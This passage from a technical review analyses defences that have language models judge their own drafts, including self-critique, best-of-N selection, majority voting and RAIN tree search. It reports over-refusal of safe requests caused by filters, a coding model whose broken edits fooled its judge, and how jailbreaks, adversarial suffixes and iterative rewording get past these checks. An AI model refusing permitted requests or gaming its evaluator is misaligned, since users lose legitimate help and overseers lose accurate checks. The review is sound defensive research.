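Bayoumi and colleagues then let another language model make up to ten attempts at each harmful request, rewording the prompt after every failure. Despite the complete defence, the attacks succeeded on 45.0% of requests with Qwen and 11.7% with Llama, compared with 9.7% and 4.0% for one attempt from a fixed set. If every attempt on every request had an independent 9.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed on 64% of requests with Qwen. The actual rate was lower, presumably because some requests are much harder than others. An attacker that never saw the model's replies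 still succeeded on 41 of 100 requests with Qwen, compared with 48 for one that did, so making refusals less informative would not help much.

Checking a model's answers after they are written can look useless on prompts from XSTest. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the filter from *LLM Self Defense* to six small open models. On average, the models answered 18.5% of unsafe requests without the filter and only slightly fewer, 16.8%, with it, while outright refusals of safe requests rose from 4.5% to 12.8%. Llama 3.1 8B answered 7.5% of the unsafe requests with or without the filter, but its refusals of safe ones rose from 4.8% to 19.2%.

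GPT-4o mini labelled these responses, and the researchers checked 200 of the labels by hand. The labels recorded whether a model had complied, not whether its answer was harmful. A model can respond to an unsafe request with harmless general information, and a filter would be right to let that through. This may explain why the filter caught so little, but the extra refusals of safe requests were still mistakes. Bayoumi and colleagues also found little improvement on XSTest's unsafe requests, where their complete defence raised Qwen's refusals only from 88.5% to 90.0%.

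### Teaching a model to check itself

Training can make self-checking much more effective. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, taught small models to summarise their intended answer in one to five sentences, check the summary against written safety policies, and only then answer or refuse. Users see only the answer or refusal. The idea is that a disguised request may look innocent, but the answer to it reveals the harm. The 80,000 training examples came from other language models, including an uncensored one used to supply harmful answers to check.

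Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of safe responses from 65% to 96% on a set of harmful requests, most of them disguised using jailbreaks, according to a HarmBench classifier. The model also refused fewer harmless requests. Across three sets of them, its refusal rate fell from 6.7% to 5.0%, as judged by Llama 3.3 70B. Its average score on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell by about two percentage points.

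The training also improved the repair step for self-harm. A plain refusal can be a bad response to someone who talks about hurting themselves, so the researchers included about 500 examples of supportive answers. On 153 test requests about self-harm, two large language models preferred the trained Llama's responses to a plain refusal about 95% of the time.

Simply asking a stronger model to reflect on safety worked less well. On two kinds of jailbreak, OpenAI's o4-mini responded safely 80% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 76%, compared with 93% for the much smaller trained Llama. Cao and colleagues conclude that models need training in the safety policies themselves. But the comparison covers models from early 2025, and Llama Guard, which scored the responses, had also helped select the training examples.

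Reasoning models don't reliably correct themselves without such training. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) gave four open reasoning models 1,000 disguised harmful requests and scored both the reasoning and the final answers with OpenAI's moderation service. Most of the reasoning stayed harmless, but when it became harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too. In mathematics, by contrast, a model can often notice a mistake in its reasoning and still reach the right result.

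*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) trained models on these failures. An outside guard model finds the point where the reasoning turns unsafe, and the software cuts the text there. The model being trained then practises continuing from that point to a safe answer. This made the models more robust to jailbreaks, including unfamiliar ones. Because the guard finds the unsafe reasoning during training, the result is stronger evidence that models can learn to repair such reasoning than that they can find it unaided.

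### Harm the model does not recognise

Self-critique works best when an attack makes a model write harmful content that the model can still detect. For example, adversarial suffixes made Vicuna comply with nearly every harmful request, yet Vicuna could still identify the harm in its answers.

Other attacks also make harm harder for the model to recognise. Language games alter words by simple rules, as Pig Latin does, and Qwen still gave harmful answers to 85% of these prompts with checks running to the end. *Think Twice, Generate Once* attributes such failures to the model's judgement, since the method can act only on harm that the model recognises. Recognition may also depend on training. On the same language games, the rate of harmful answers from a version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training fell from 99.6% to 1.3%. That version may simply have flagged more text of every kind,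 although its summaries of harmless chats did not get worse.

Asking a model to think again also can't supply a fact it never learned, such as that two medicines are dangerous together. Most of the evidence comes from reasoning tasks, not tests of harm. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, concludes that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer, and that a separately trained critic improves reasoning.

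Self-critique can also fail when an attacker has influenced the context in which the model judges itself. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) tested this with planted preferences rather than harmful content. GPT-4o mini adopted them in 75% of 100 trials, and the rate did not change when it was told to verify its answer first. The same instruction lowered the rate considerably for some other models and raised it for others. The check took place in the context that contained the planted preference, so a check in a fresh context might have worked better.

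A self-judge and an outside detector can each catch some harmful requests that the other misses. *Think Twice, Generate Once* compared self-checking with PromptGuard, a small model that screens users' prompts, on Qwen 2.5 14B. The CodeChameleon attack, which hides requests in coding tasks, succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, 31% with self-checking and 0% with PromptGuard. On the plainer requests in HExPHI, PromptGuard left the rate of harmful answers at about 35%, while self-checking cut it to 8%.

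## How do the judge's errors limit choosing among many drafts?

The software can have the model write several drafts of the same answer and release one that the judge passes, instead of repairing a harmful draft. This is called best-of-*N* selection, where *N* is the number of drafts. Designers like it because even a model that usually writes harmful text will probably produce something harmless given enough drafts. If each draft has a 30% chance of being harmless, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten is harmless.

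The user sees only one draft, though, so the judge has to choose which one. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that Llama 3 8B, with enough attempts, wrote at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Selecting its most frequent answer gave a correct result on only about 43%.

### Choosing at random among passed drafts

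Suppose the software writes *N* drafts, discards those that the judge flags, and releases one of the rest at random. If the judge flags them all, it releases nothing. With the harmless share *h*, miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *r*, a draft is harmless and passes with probability *h*(1 − *r*). It is harmful and passes with probability (1 − *h*)*m*. The total probability that a draft passes is

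*s* = *h*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *h*)*m*.

All *N* drafts fail with probability (1 − *s*)^*N*, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*. Choosing at random among the passed drafts is equivalent to taking the first one that passes, because the order of the drafts carries no information. A passed draft is harmless with probability *h*(1 − *r*)/*s*. The probability of releasing a harmless answer is therefore

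[*h*(1 − *r*)/*s*] × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*].

Extra drafts change only the second factor, which approaches 1. The first factor, which depends on the model and the judge, is the ceiling.

In the earlier example, 90% of drafts are harmless, and the judge misses 20% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. A draft passes with probability 0.83, and the ceiling is 0.81/0.83, or 97.6%. One draft gives a harmless answer 81% of the time, two drafts do so 94.8% of the time, and five almost reach the ceiling. Even with ten thousand drafts, 2.4% of the released answers would be harmful, the same share as with a simple filter.

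False alarms mostly waste time. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that software that keeps writing until a draft passes needs 1/*s* drafts on average, or 1.2 in the example. But false alarms do real damage when there is no second draft. Iyengar examined an AI agent that fixes faults in software, with a language model checking its patches. A single attempt fixed 32.5% of the faults without the check but 25.1% with it, because the checker rejected some working patches.

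The formula assumes that drafts for the same prompt are independent. Real drafts can be near copies of one another, and ten near copies offer much less choice than ten independent drafts. Iyengar does not model this and warns that it could bias the predictions when *N* is large.

### How accurate the judge has to be

The ceiling is easier to work with as odds, meaning the number of harmless answers for each harmful one. As the earlier formula for filtering implies, the odds at the ceiling are

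*h*/(1 − *h*) × (1 − *r*)/*m*.

The first part is the odds before judging. In the example, the judge multiplies them by 4.5, from 9 to 40.5. Cutting the harmful share from 10% to 0.1% would mean raising the odds from 9 to 999, a factor of 111. Since 1 − *r* can't exceed 1, the miss rate would have to be 0.9% or lower. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it would have to be at most about 0.8%.

Few of the judges tested on harm come close to that. Qwen 2.5 32B, which had the highest Youden index in Hu's comparison, would multiply the odds of a harmless answer by 9, reducing a 10% harmful share to 1.2%. When Qwen 2.5 7B judged its own finished answers in the experiment by Bayoumi and colleagues, its error rates gave a factor of only about 1.8, which would reduce 10% to about 6%, however many drafts it wrote.

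Reducing misses therefore matters much more than reducing false alarms. Halving a 20% miss rate doubles the factor, while halving a 10% false-alarm rate raises it by less than 6%. The Youden index, *J*, obscures this difference. Mukherjee and colleagues show that when the software releases the first draft to pass, its shortfall from a perfect result depends linearly on *J*. In the notation used here, the harmful share of the released answers is

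(1 − *h*)(1 − *hJ*/*s*).

When *J* is zero, the judge's verdicts carry no information and the harmful share is 1 − *h*, so extra drafts don't reduce it. But the pass rate *s* also depends on the judge's errors, so two judges with the same *J* can leave different harmful shares, as in the earlier example with swapped error rates.

A developer can't assume that the miss rate will stay the same when the model improves. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Iyengar measured how often wrong programs passed the basic tests. The rate rose from 1.5% for programs by the weak model Vicuna 7B to 31% for those by GPT-4o, and it correlated closely with ability across 17 models. Better models apparently make subtler mistakes. In mathematics, 19 scoring models showed a similar pattern at a fixed threshold, but it disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each writer. A safer language model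 might likewise write fewer harmful drafts that are harder to catch, which would cancel part of the gain in *h*. These experiments haven't shown this for harm, but measuring the judge again after each change to the model would reveal it.

### Easy and difficult prompts

So far *h* has been a single number, but in practice it varies from prompt to prompt. A model might answer a cooking question harmlessly 99% of the time and a clever jailbreak only 10% of the time. Averaging *h* over such prompts before applying the formula makes the judge look better than it is.

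Suppose a judge has a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 30%, and the harmless share *h* is 0.99 for half of the prompts and 0.10 for the other half. The average harmless share is 0.545, and putting that into the formula gives a ceiling of 78%. Computed separately, the ceilings are 99.7% for the easy prompts and 25% for the difficult ones. The system's real ceiling is the average of these two, 62%.

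The pooled figure correctly describes the answers released after a single draft, when most of the difficult prompts get no answer because the judge flags the draft. With more drafts, the share of difficult prompts that get an answer rises toward the share for easier prompts.

| Drafts per prompt | Harmless answer | Harmful answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 14% | 37% |
| 2 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
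| 5 | 61% | 34% | 5% |
| 16 | 62% | 38% | under 1% |

Going from one draft to sixteen raises the share of prompts that get a harmless answer by 13 percentage points and the share that get a harmful one by 24. The judge's error rates are the same for every draft, but the extra drafts go mainly to prompts where a draft that passes the judge is usually harmful. A developer who tested with one draft per prompt would find 22% of the released answers harmful and would not expect that share to reach 38% with sixteen drafts.

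Differences in difficulty between problems also slow the search for a good draft. In Iyengar's data, Llama 3 8B solved a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Variation in the miss rate between prompts can instead raise the average ceiling. Suppose the judge passes every harmful draft on 30% of the difficult prompts and catches every one on the other 70%. Its overall miss rate on the difficult prompts is still 30%, but their average ceiling rises from 25% to 73%. Drafting again can help on prompts where the judge recognises the harm. On the prompts where it passes every harmful draft, selection leaves only 9% of the answers harmless, slightly fewer than with no judge. A developer therefore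 needs to know which prompts the misses fall on as well as how many there are.

### Asking for several verdicts

Asking a judge several times and following the majority helps less than it would if the verdicts were independent, because a judge that misses a harmful draft once will tend to miss it again. If a judge missed 20% of harmful drafts and its verdicts were independent, a majority of three verdicts would miss 10% and a majority of nine would miss 2%.

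Iyengar represents this by giving each draft its own probability of passing a single check. With enough checks, a majority vote passes nearly every draft whose probability is above one half and rejects nearly every draft below it. Voting thus makes the verdicts more consistent, which helps only if most verdicts on that draft were right to begin with. If *m*₁ and *r*₁ are the error rates of one verdict, and *m*ₖ and *r*ₖ those of a majority of *k*, voting lowers the ceiling exactly when

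*m*ₖ/*m*₁ > (1 − *r*ₖ)/(1 − *r*₁).

Voting over repeated checks does harm when it raises the pass rate of bad drafts by a larger factor than that of good ones. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of the wrong answers have a 75% chance of passing each check, and the other 40% have a 5% chance. A single check then passes 47% of the wrong answers, and a very large vote passes 60%. If 90% of the correct answers always pass and the rest never do, voting doesn't change their pass rate. With 40% of all answers correct, voting therefore lowers the ceiling on accuracy from 56% to 50%.

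A higher miss rate doesn't by itself make voting harmful. If the wrong answers stay the same but each correct answer has a 60% chance of passing a check, a large vote passes all the correct answers, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%. Voting has no effect when a judge always repeats its first verdict. The judges Biskupski and Kleber tested came close to this, giving the same verdict at least 95% of the time at low randomness.

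Iyengar tested the condition with eight language models that had judged Llama 3.1 70B's answers to questions from MATH-500, a selection of mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each verdict came from one of the eight models, picked at random.

| Effect of nine verdicts instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that pass | 5% more | 25% fewer |
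| Correct answers that pass | 3% more | 7% more |
| Average ceiling | unchanged at about 72% | from 57% to 64% |
| Change in correct releases with 64 drafts | almost none | +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, voting lowered the ceiling for 61% of the problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, compared with about 15% expected from independent judges of the same average accuracy. Voting makes these plausible wrong answers more likely to be accepted. On GPQA, the judges' mistakes were less widely shared, and the ceiling rose for 86% of the questions. A designer can't tell in advance which case applies, and pooled error rates are a poor guide. They predicted a gain of 10.0 points on GPQA, but the actual gain was 4.8.

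Iyengar's votes at least came from different models. Nine verdicts from a single self-judge would be less varied, so they would probably help less.

How much variety do different models provide? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put the question to nine models from seven companies. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labelled each item. Kohli measured the average correlation between the judges' errors, *φ*, and converted it into an equivalent number of independent votes,

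*k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*],

where *k* is the number of judges. With *φ* = 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited supply of similar judges would be worth about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped, and asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Models from different companies were not much more independent than models from the same company, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

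Some of these items are ambiguous, and the task has nothing to do with harm, but *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) found the same kind of overlap when it compared safety judges with human labels. A judge called Jev confidently passed 30 harmful responses, and Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of them. Requiring both judges to pass a response would therefore have cut Jev's confident misses from 30 to 15, whereas if the judges' errors had been independent, it would have cut them to about 3. The smaller reduction is still worthwhile, but it requires using a second model rather than asking the first one another question.

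### Releasing the highest-scoring draft

Many systems release the draft with the best score instead of choosing at random among those that pass. As the number of drafts grows, the released draft almost always comes from the very top of the score range, so the ceiling becomes the share of top-scoring drafts that are harmless. Iyengar proves this and notes that this ceiling can be higher or lower than the harmless share among all drafts that pass.

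A judge's average ranking accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy among the top-scoring drafts. Suppose 90% of a model's drafts for some prompt are harmless. Out of every 1,000 drafts, the judge gives the best possible score to 9 harmless and 6 harmful ones, a middling score to the other 891 harmless ones, and a low score to the other 94 harmful ones. This judge has an AUROC of 0.94, which looks excellent. With two drafts, the highest-scoring one is harmless 98% of the time. That falls to 94% with ten drafts and 69% with a hundred, and approaches 60% as the number grows further. Selecting from a very large number of drafts would therefore produce harmful outputs about four times as often as releasing the first draft unjudged.

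In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) express the same limit through the ROC curve, which plots the share of good drafts that pass against the share of bad drafts that pass as the threshold varies. At the strict end, the curve's slope is the ratio (1 − *r*)/*m* for the few drafts with the best scores. The odds at the ceiling are *h*/(1 − *h*) multiplied by that slope. Writing new drafts until one clears a threshold leads to the same limit as the threshold gets stricter. For a given number of drafts, this usually does better than picking the draft with the top score, but the advantage disappears as the number grows.

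Results with few drafts provably can't predict results with many. Accuracy with few drafts depends on how well the judge rejects the worst ones, while accuracy with many depends on how well it ranks the best. Whatever accuracy a developer measures up to some number of drafts, the eventual accuracy could still be anything from 0% to 100%. If a higher score always means a better chance of being correct, extra drafts never lower accuracy, but early results still can't show whether it will level off or reach 100%. On school mathematics problems, with drafts written by a small Qwen model, judges with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters did equally well with few drafts and differed only with more.

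Choosing drafts by real scores can work better or worse than choosing by verdicts. Iyengar tested the combined score from Weaver, a system that merges many weak judges. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by verdicts. On GPQA, it was correct about 43% of the time, which was worse than using a single verdict.

A safety system often uses one score to filter out harmful drafts and another to find the most helpful of the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show how these scores can work against each other. They had Qwen 2.5 7B write 256 responses to each of 714 harmful requests and filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3. For each request, they released the remaining response rated highest by Beaver, a reward model, which is a model that scores how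 good a response is. They then used the HarmBench classifier to check whether the released response was harmful.

The harmful share of released responses rose from 9.1% with one draft to 13.4% with 256. The gap between this share and that of a random choice among the same drafts that passed the filter also grew with the number of drafts. Replacing Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, lowered the harmful share to 6.8%. The drafts, filter and labels were identical, so the difference came entirely from the ranking.

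The system could fail in two ways. With 256 drafts, 1.6% of releases were harmful because no harmless draft had passed the filter. In all the other failures, a harmless draft was available but a harmful one outranked it, which happened in 11.7% of releases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. One plausible reason is that a reward model may prefer a full answer to a refusal, and a harmful draft that passes the filter is often a full answer.

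In theory, this effect can defeat a very good filter. Suppose 1% of drafts are harmful, pass the filter and have a higher reward than any harmless draft. The system then releases a harmful answer at least 63% of the time with 100 drafts and 99% with 500. Wachi and colleagues propose limiting how far the selection can depart from a random choice among the drafts that pass. This limits the damage but doesn't remove harmful drafts that have passed the filter. With Skywork, it did slightly worse than picking the top score, at 8.7%.

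The HarmBench classifier makes errors, so the exact rates are uncertain. The comparison between the two reward models is more reliable because both used the same labels. It also suggests that a model rating its own drafts for both harm and helpfulness could choose at random among those that pass the harm check. This avoids rewarding whatever makes a harmful draft look helpful, but it lowers quality somewhat.

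### When refusing is better than drafting again

Releasing a wrong draft can do much more harm than releasing a correct one does good. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this with code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Models wrote programs for HumanEval tasks until one passed the basic tests, and a much larger set of tests then checked whether it was correct. Each correct program earned 1 point, and submitting nothing earned 0. A wrong program that passed the basic tests lost between 0 and 8 points, depending on how harmful a bug was assumed to be.

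Even though making more attempts carried no penalty, the best number was often small. When the penalty for a wrong program was 4 points, none of the four Llama models gained from more than five attempts. Stroebl and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the process, using rates measured on HumanEval. When the penalty for a wrong program was ten times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was zero for almost all the models, meaning it was better not to use them.

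Further attempts become less useful because the tasks are a mixture of easy and difficult ones. In the published figures for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of the tasks are classed as easy and the rest as difficult. The model writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on difficult ones. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so the first attempt delivers a correct program on 56% of the tasks and a wrong one on 11%. If a correct program gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 10, the first attempt's expected loss of 1.1 points outweighs its expected gain of 0.56. If a wrong program loses only 1 point, the first two attempts are worthwhile, but a third adds 2.8 percentage points of correct programs and 3.9 of wrong ones, because most of the tasks that remain by then are difficult.

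A programmer who submits nothing has failed, but a chatbot can refuse when no draft passes, and a refusal is usually harmless. Refusing still fails a user whose request was innocent or who is in distress. If refusals count as harmless and the system picks its answer at random from the drafts that pass, generating more drafts never makes it safer. The extra drafts only turn refusals into answers, some of them harmful. In the example with easy and difficult prompts, 14% of prompts receive a harmful answer with one draft and 38% with sixteen.

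For a single prompt, the decision to answer doesn't depend on the number of drafts. If a harmful answer costs *c* times what a harmless one gains, and a refusal counts as zero, releasing a passed draft is worthwhile when

*h*/(1 − *h*) × (1 − *r*)/*m* > *c*.

The left side is the odds at the ceiling. For the running example it is 40.5, so releasing drafts that the judge passes makes sense if a harmful answer is up to 40 times as bad as a harmless one is good. For the difficult prompts with *h* = 0.10 it is one third, so refusing makes sense if a harmful answer is more than a third as bad as a harmless one is good.

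The software can't observe *h* for a new prompt, but it can use the judge's verdicts to estimate whether the prompt is difficult. In the mixed example, the judge flags 10.6% of drafts on easy prompts and 64% on difficult ones. If it flags the first draft, there is an 86% chance that the prompt is difficult, which is a reason to refuse instead of trying again. The software could also write sixteen drafts and refuse whenever the judge flags more than six of them. It would then give a harmless answer to about 50% of the prompts and a harmful one to about 1%, compared with 49% and 14% for a single draft. If a harmful answer loses ten times as much as a harmless one gains, this turns an expected loss into a gain.

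That result depends on the judge flagging many drafts whenever the model often writes harmful ones. If the judge can't recognize a certain kind of harm, it would pass nearly all sixteen drafts, so a dangerous prompt would look like an easy one.

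## Can a weak judge guide a search through partial drafts?

A search uses the judge on partial drafts, whereas choosing among finished drafts uses it only after the model has written them all. The software has the model continue the drafts that the judge rates favourably, and it backtracks from openings that lead to harmful text.

The original example is RAIN (Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference). Li and colleagues, who developed it, argued that a self-judge only slightly better than random guessing is already useful, because the search can build on its small advantage.

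### How RAIN writes an answer

RAIN builds an answer a few tokens at a time. Each short run of tokens is a node in a tree, and the nodes below it are possible continuations. RAIN explores the tree in repeated rounds before adding the next run to the answer.

Each round starts from the text already fixed and moves down the tree. At every level, the software picks the run with the highest value of

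*v* + *c* × *u*, where *u* = *p* × √(total visits) / (1 + *n*).

Here *v* is the run's average harmlessness score so far, *p* is the probability that the model gives it, and *n* is the number of times the search has visited it. The total counts visits to the run and its alternatives. The first term favours runs that have scored well, and the second favours likely runs that the search has visited less often. The constant *c*, set to 2 in the experiments, balances the two terms. Suppose two runs each have a probability of 0.4, but one averages 0.5 after eight visits and the other 0.2 after one visit. The rule gives them values of 0.77 and 1.40, so the software tries the second run again.

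At the end of a branch, the model judges the whole text so far. It chooses between option A, "harmless", and option B, "harmful", then answers again with the two labels swapped. The software counts "harmless" as +1 and "harmful" as −1 and averages the two scores, so a model that always picks option A gives every text a neutral score of 0.

The software then updates every run on the path. A run's value is the average score of all the explored texts that begin with it. The value of "Robbing is", for instance, averages the scores of "Robbing is illegal" and "Robbing is a serious offense". An opening's value therefore reflects the texts it leads to, even if the opening is too short to be harmful itself. The software also gives part of the score to alternatives that a small separate model rates as similar in meaning, and counts this as a fraction of a visit to them. If all the continuations at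 some point score badly and resemble one another, the software adds a new one.

Finally, the software samples further continuations for the branch it has just judged, rewinds to the fixed text and starts another round. It stops when the most-visited run has a high enough value or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. It then permanently adds the most-visited run to the answer. Choosing by visits partly protects against picking a run that scored well on a single lucky verdict.

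### What the search achieved

Li and colleagues tested RAIN on sensitive questions from an Anthropic dataset, with GPT-4 deciding whether the answers were harmless. They compared RAIN with having the model generate one answer, and with having it generate 500 and select the one it rated highest.

| Model | Accuracy as a judge | Harmless, one draft | Harmless, best of 500 | Harmless, RAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
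| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 52% | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% |
| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% |

Accuracy as a judge was 60% for LLaMA 13B, 61% for LLaMA-2 13B, 84% for LLaMA 65B and 98% for LLaMA-2 70B. Larger models generally gained more from the search. On the much smaller GPT-neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, RAIN did no better than ordinary generation.

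The gains for the 7B models are uncertain. The test probably had 202 questions, since every harmlessness rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 202. If so, RAIN produced only ten or eleven more harmless answers for each 7B model, and chance could explain much of that. The gain for LLaMA 30B would be 30 answers, which is too many to dismiss as chance.

Ten people also rated answers by LLaMA-2 13B. They judged 89.5% harmless when the model wrote normally and 96.6% when it used RAIN. GPT-4's figures were slightly higher, at 91.1% and 98.3%, but showed almost the same improvement.

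RAIN took about four times as long as ordinary writing on the three largest models, while the 500 drafts took 500 times as long. It made small models slightly less helpful but did not do so for large ones. Many of the published examples are refusals, such as "I'm sorry, but that is not a question that I can answer", and refusing is an easy way to be harmless.

The search also made adversarial suffixes, the odd-looking strings described earlier, less effective. Against Vicuna 33B, the suffixes succeeded 94% of the time with ordinary writing and 19% with RAIN. Against Vicuna 7B, the rate fell only from 86% to 72%. Li and colleagues optimised the suffixes against ordinary writing and make no claim about attacks aimed at the search itself.

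A test unrelated to harm suggests that poor judging held the small models back. When the goal was to write positive film reviews, RAIN raised LLaMA 7B's success rate from 62% to 82%, four times its gain on harmlessness. Recognising a positive review is presumably much easier for a small model than recognising harm.

### Is beating chance enough?

Suppose each judge misses harmful drafts as often as it wrongly flags harmless ones, and its errors are independent. An accuracy of 52% then means both error rates are 48%. The formula for the ceiling on selection among finished drafts gives 66% for LLaMA 7B, 82% for LLaMA-2 7B and 95% for LLaMA 30B. RAIN exceeded all three, which is possible because it averages many verdicts and changes what the model writes next, while the ceiling applies to choosing finished drafts by single verdicts.

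Taking the majority of several verdicts can make a weak judge much more accurate. If a judge is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of eleven verdicts is right about 75% of the time. If the judge is right 81% of the time, the majority is right 99% of the time. But if the judge is right only 52% of the time, a majority of eleven is right just 55% of the time, and it would take about 285 verdicts to reach 75%.

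The same trade-off appears when the search compares two openings. Let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be the shares of their continuations that are harmless. A judge with miss rate *m* and Youden index *J* passes a continuation of the first opening with probability *m* + *h*₁*J*. With scores of +1 and −1, the long-run averages of the two openings therefore differ by

2*J*(*h*₁ − *h*₂).

Li and colleagues are right that beating chance is enough, in the sense that a search using a judge with any index above zero can rank the better opening first if it collects enough verdicts. However, the number of verdicts needed grows roughly as 1/*J*². With equal error rates, the index is 0.62 for LLaMA 30B and 0.04 for LLaMA 7B, so the smaller model would need about 240 times as many verdicts to tell the same openings apart, which may be far too many to be practical.

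The argument also requires the judge's error rates to be the same after every opening. Suppose 80% of the continuations of a blunt opening are harmless, and the judge misses 20% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. It passes 76% of all continuations. A polite opening leads to harmless text only 50% of the time, but the politeness raises the miss rate to 70%. The judge passes 80% of these continuations, so the search picks the worse opening, and collecting more verdicts makes that choice more certain.

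It is also doubtful that the errors in RAIN's verdicts are independent, because the texts it averages over share an opening and one model judges them all. In Kohli's test, nine different models were worth only about two independent votes. But RAIN's verdicts concern different continuations, which should vary the errors more than judging the same text again.

### What 52% accuracy leaves out

Li and colleagues don't report how many of the texts in their accuracy test were harmful, which makes the accuracies hard to interpret. If the test used the models' ordinary drafts, always answering "harmless" would have been right 64% of the time for LLaMA 7B, well above the judge's 52%. For LLaMA 30B, always answering "harmless" would also have narrowly beaten the judge's 81%.

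This shows how little a judge's accuracy determines about its value to a search. It doesn't prove that the judges were useless, as a constant answer would be. On LLaMA 7B's ordinary drafts, a judge could be 52% accurate by catching every harmful draft and wrongly flagging 75% of the harmless ones. Selecting from enough drafts would then give a harmless answer every time. Another judge could be equally accurate while passing every harmful draft and flagging 19% of the harmless ones. Selection would then make the model worse, giving harmless answers at most 59% of the time. The 66% figure assumes that the two error rates are equal.

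LLaMA 7B may be a more useful judge than its 52% accuracy suggests, because it judges each text twice with the labels swapped. Suppose it picks the same letter both times on 90% of texts, so that one of its two answers is right and the score is 0. If it is right on 70% of the remaining texts, its accuracy over all the single answers is 52%. The search would then get few informative scores, but those few would be fairly reliable. Li and colleagues' figures aren't enough to confirm this, but it would help explain how RAIN gained anything from a judge with 52% accuracy.

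### Why did 500 drafts fall short?

The model probably had harmless drafts to choose from and failed to choose them. Even on a question where only 1% of drafts are harmless, 500 independent drafts would include at least one harmless one 99% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that the space of possible text is too large to explore by writing drafts at random, but that seems unlikely to be the main problem.

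Differences between questions are a better explanation because they lower the average ceiling, as in the earlier example with easy and difficult prompts. In the extreme case, LLaMA 7B would answer 64.4% of the questions harmlessly every time and the rest harmfully every time, so selecting among drafts would not change its score. Smaller differences could explain why LLaMA 30B reached 88% with 500 drafts, well short of 95%.

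We can also only infer why RAIN did better. Besides averaging verdicts, it can commit early to an opening such as "I'm sorry, but", which makes a harmful continuation unlikely. A set of 500 drafts might also contain such refusals, but the model would have to choose them based on a single judgement of the finished text.

The search may also help even if the model cannot judge its drafts. Its selection rule favours runs of tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and such text may be less harmful than randomly sampled text. Running RAIN with random verdicts would separate this effect from the judge's, but Li and colleagues report no such test. RAIN's failure on the GPT-neo models is indirect evidence that the search alone does little, provided those models judged no better than chance.

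### Tree search for databases and mathematics

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, varied the judge's accuracy directly, though on tasks that didn't involve harm. Their models wrote SQL database queries, and short Python programs to solve school mathematics problems. The researchers simulated a judge with access to the correct result, which gave each query or program its true score with a chosen probability and otherwise reversed the score.

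Tree search consistently did worse than re-ranking, which is best-of-*N* selection among complete programs, when the judge's accuracy was set to 80% or lower. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to beat re-ranking. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower, mainly because the software had to complete many partial programs before the judge could score them. In preliminary tests, language models did poorly at judging the partial programs directly.

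The researchers also tested real judges, including CodeLlama 13B judging its own programs. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. Spider is a set of database questions. In the "program run" columns, the judge also receives the result of running the program.

| Method | Spider | Spider, program run | Mathematics | Mathematics, program run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program, no judge | 62.3 | 62.3 | 39.4 | 39.4 |
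| Re-ranking | 57.5 | 65.5 | 39.7 | 42.8 |
| Repeated correction | 51.7 | 62.0 | 10.2 | 42.2 |
| Tree search | 55.5 | 62.5 | 41.0 | 46.0 |

On Spider, the self-judge made all three methods worse than writing one program with no judge. Running the programs helped much more than changing the method, because it raised the judge's accuracy at picking the better of two programs from 58% to 84%. In mathematics, tree search was tested on only 100 problems, and its lead over re-ranking was not statistically significant.

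The 10.2% for repeated correction shows how a search can exploit its judge. When asked to fix a program, CodeLlama often added explanations in English. These versions no longer ran, but the judge scored them higher, perhaps because they shared words with the problem.

RAIN gained from judges that were less than 90% accurate, likely because it scores a step by the average score of its completions, while Chen and colleagues used the best score. Suppose a bad step leads to five wrong programs and the judge is 80% accurate. There is a 67% chance that the judge mistakenly gives at least one of them a high score, which makes the best score high. The average would still be low in most cases.

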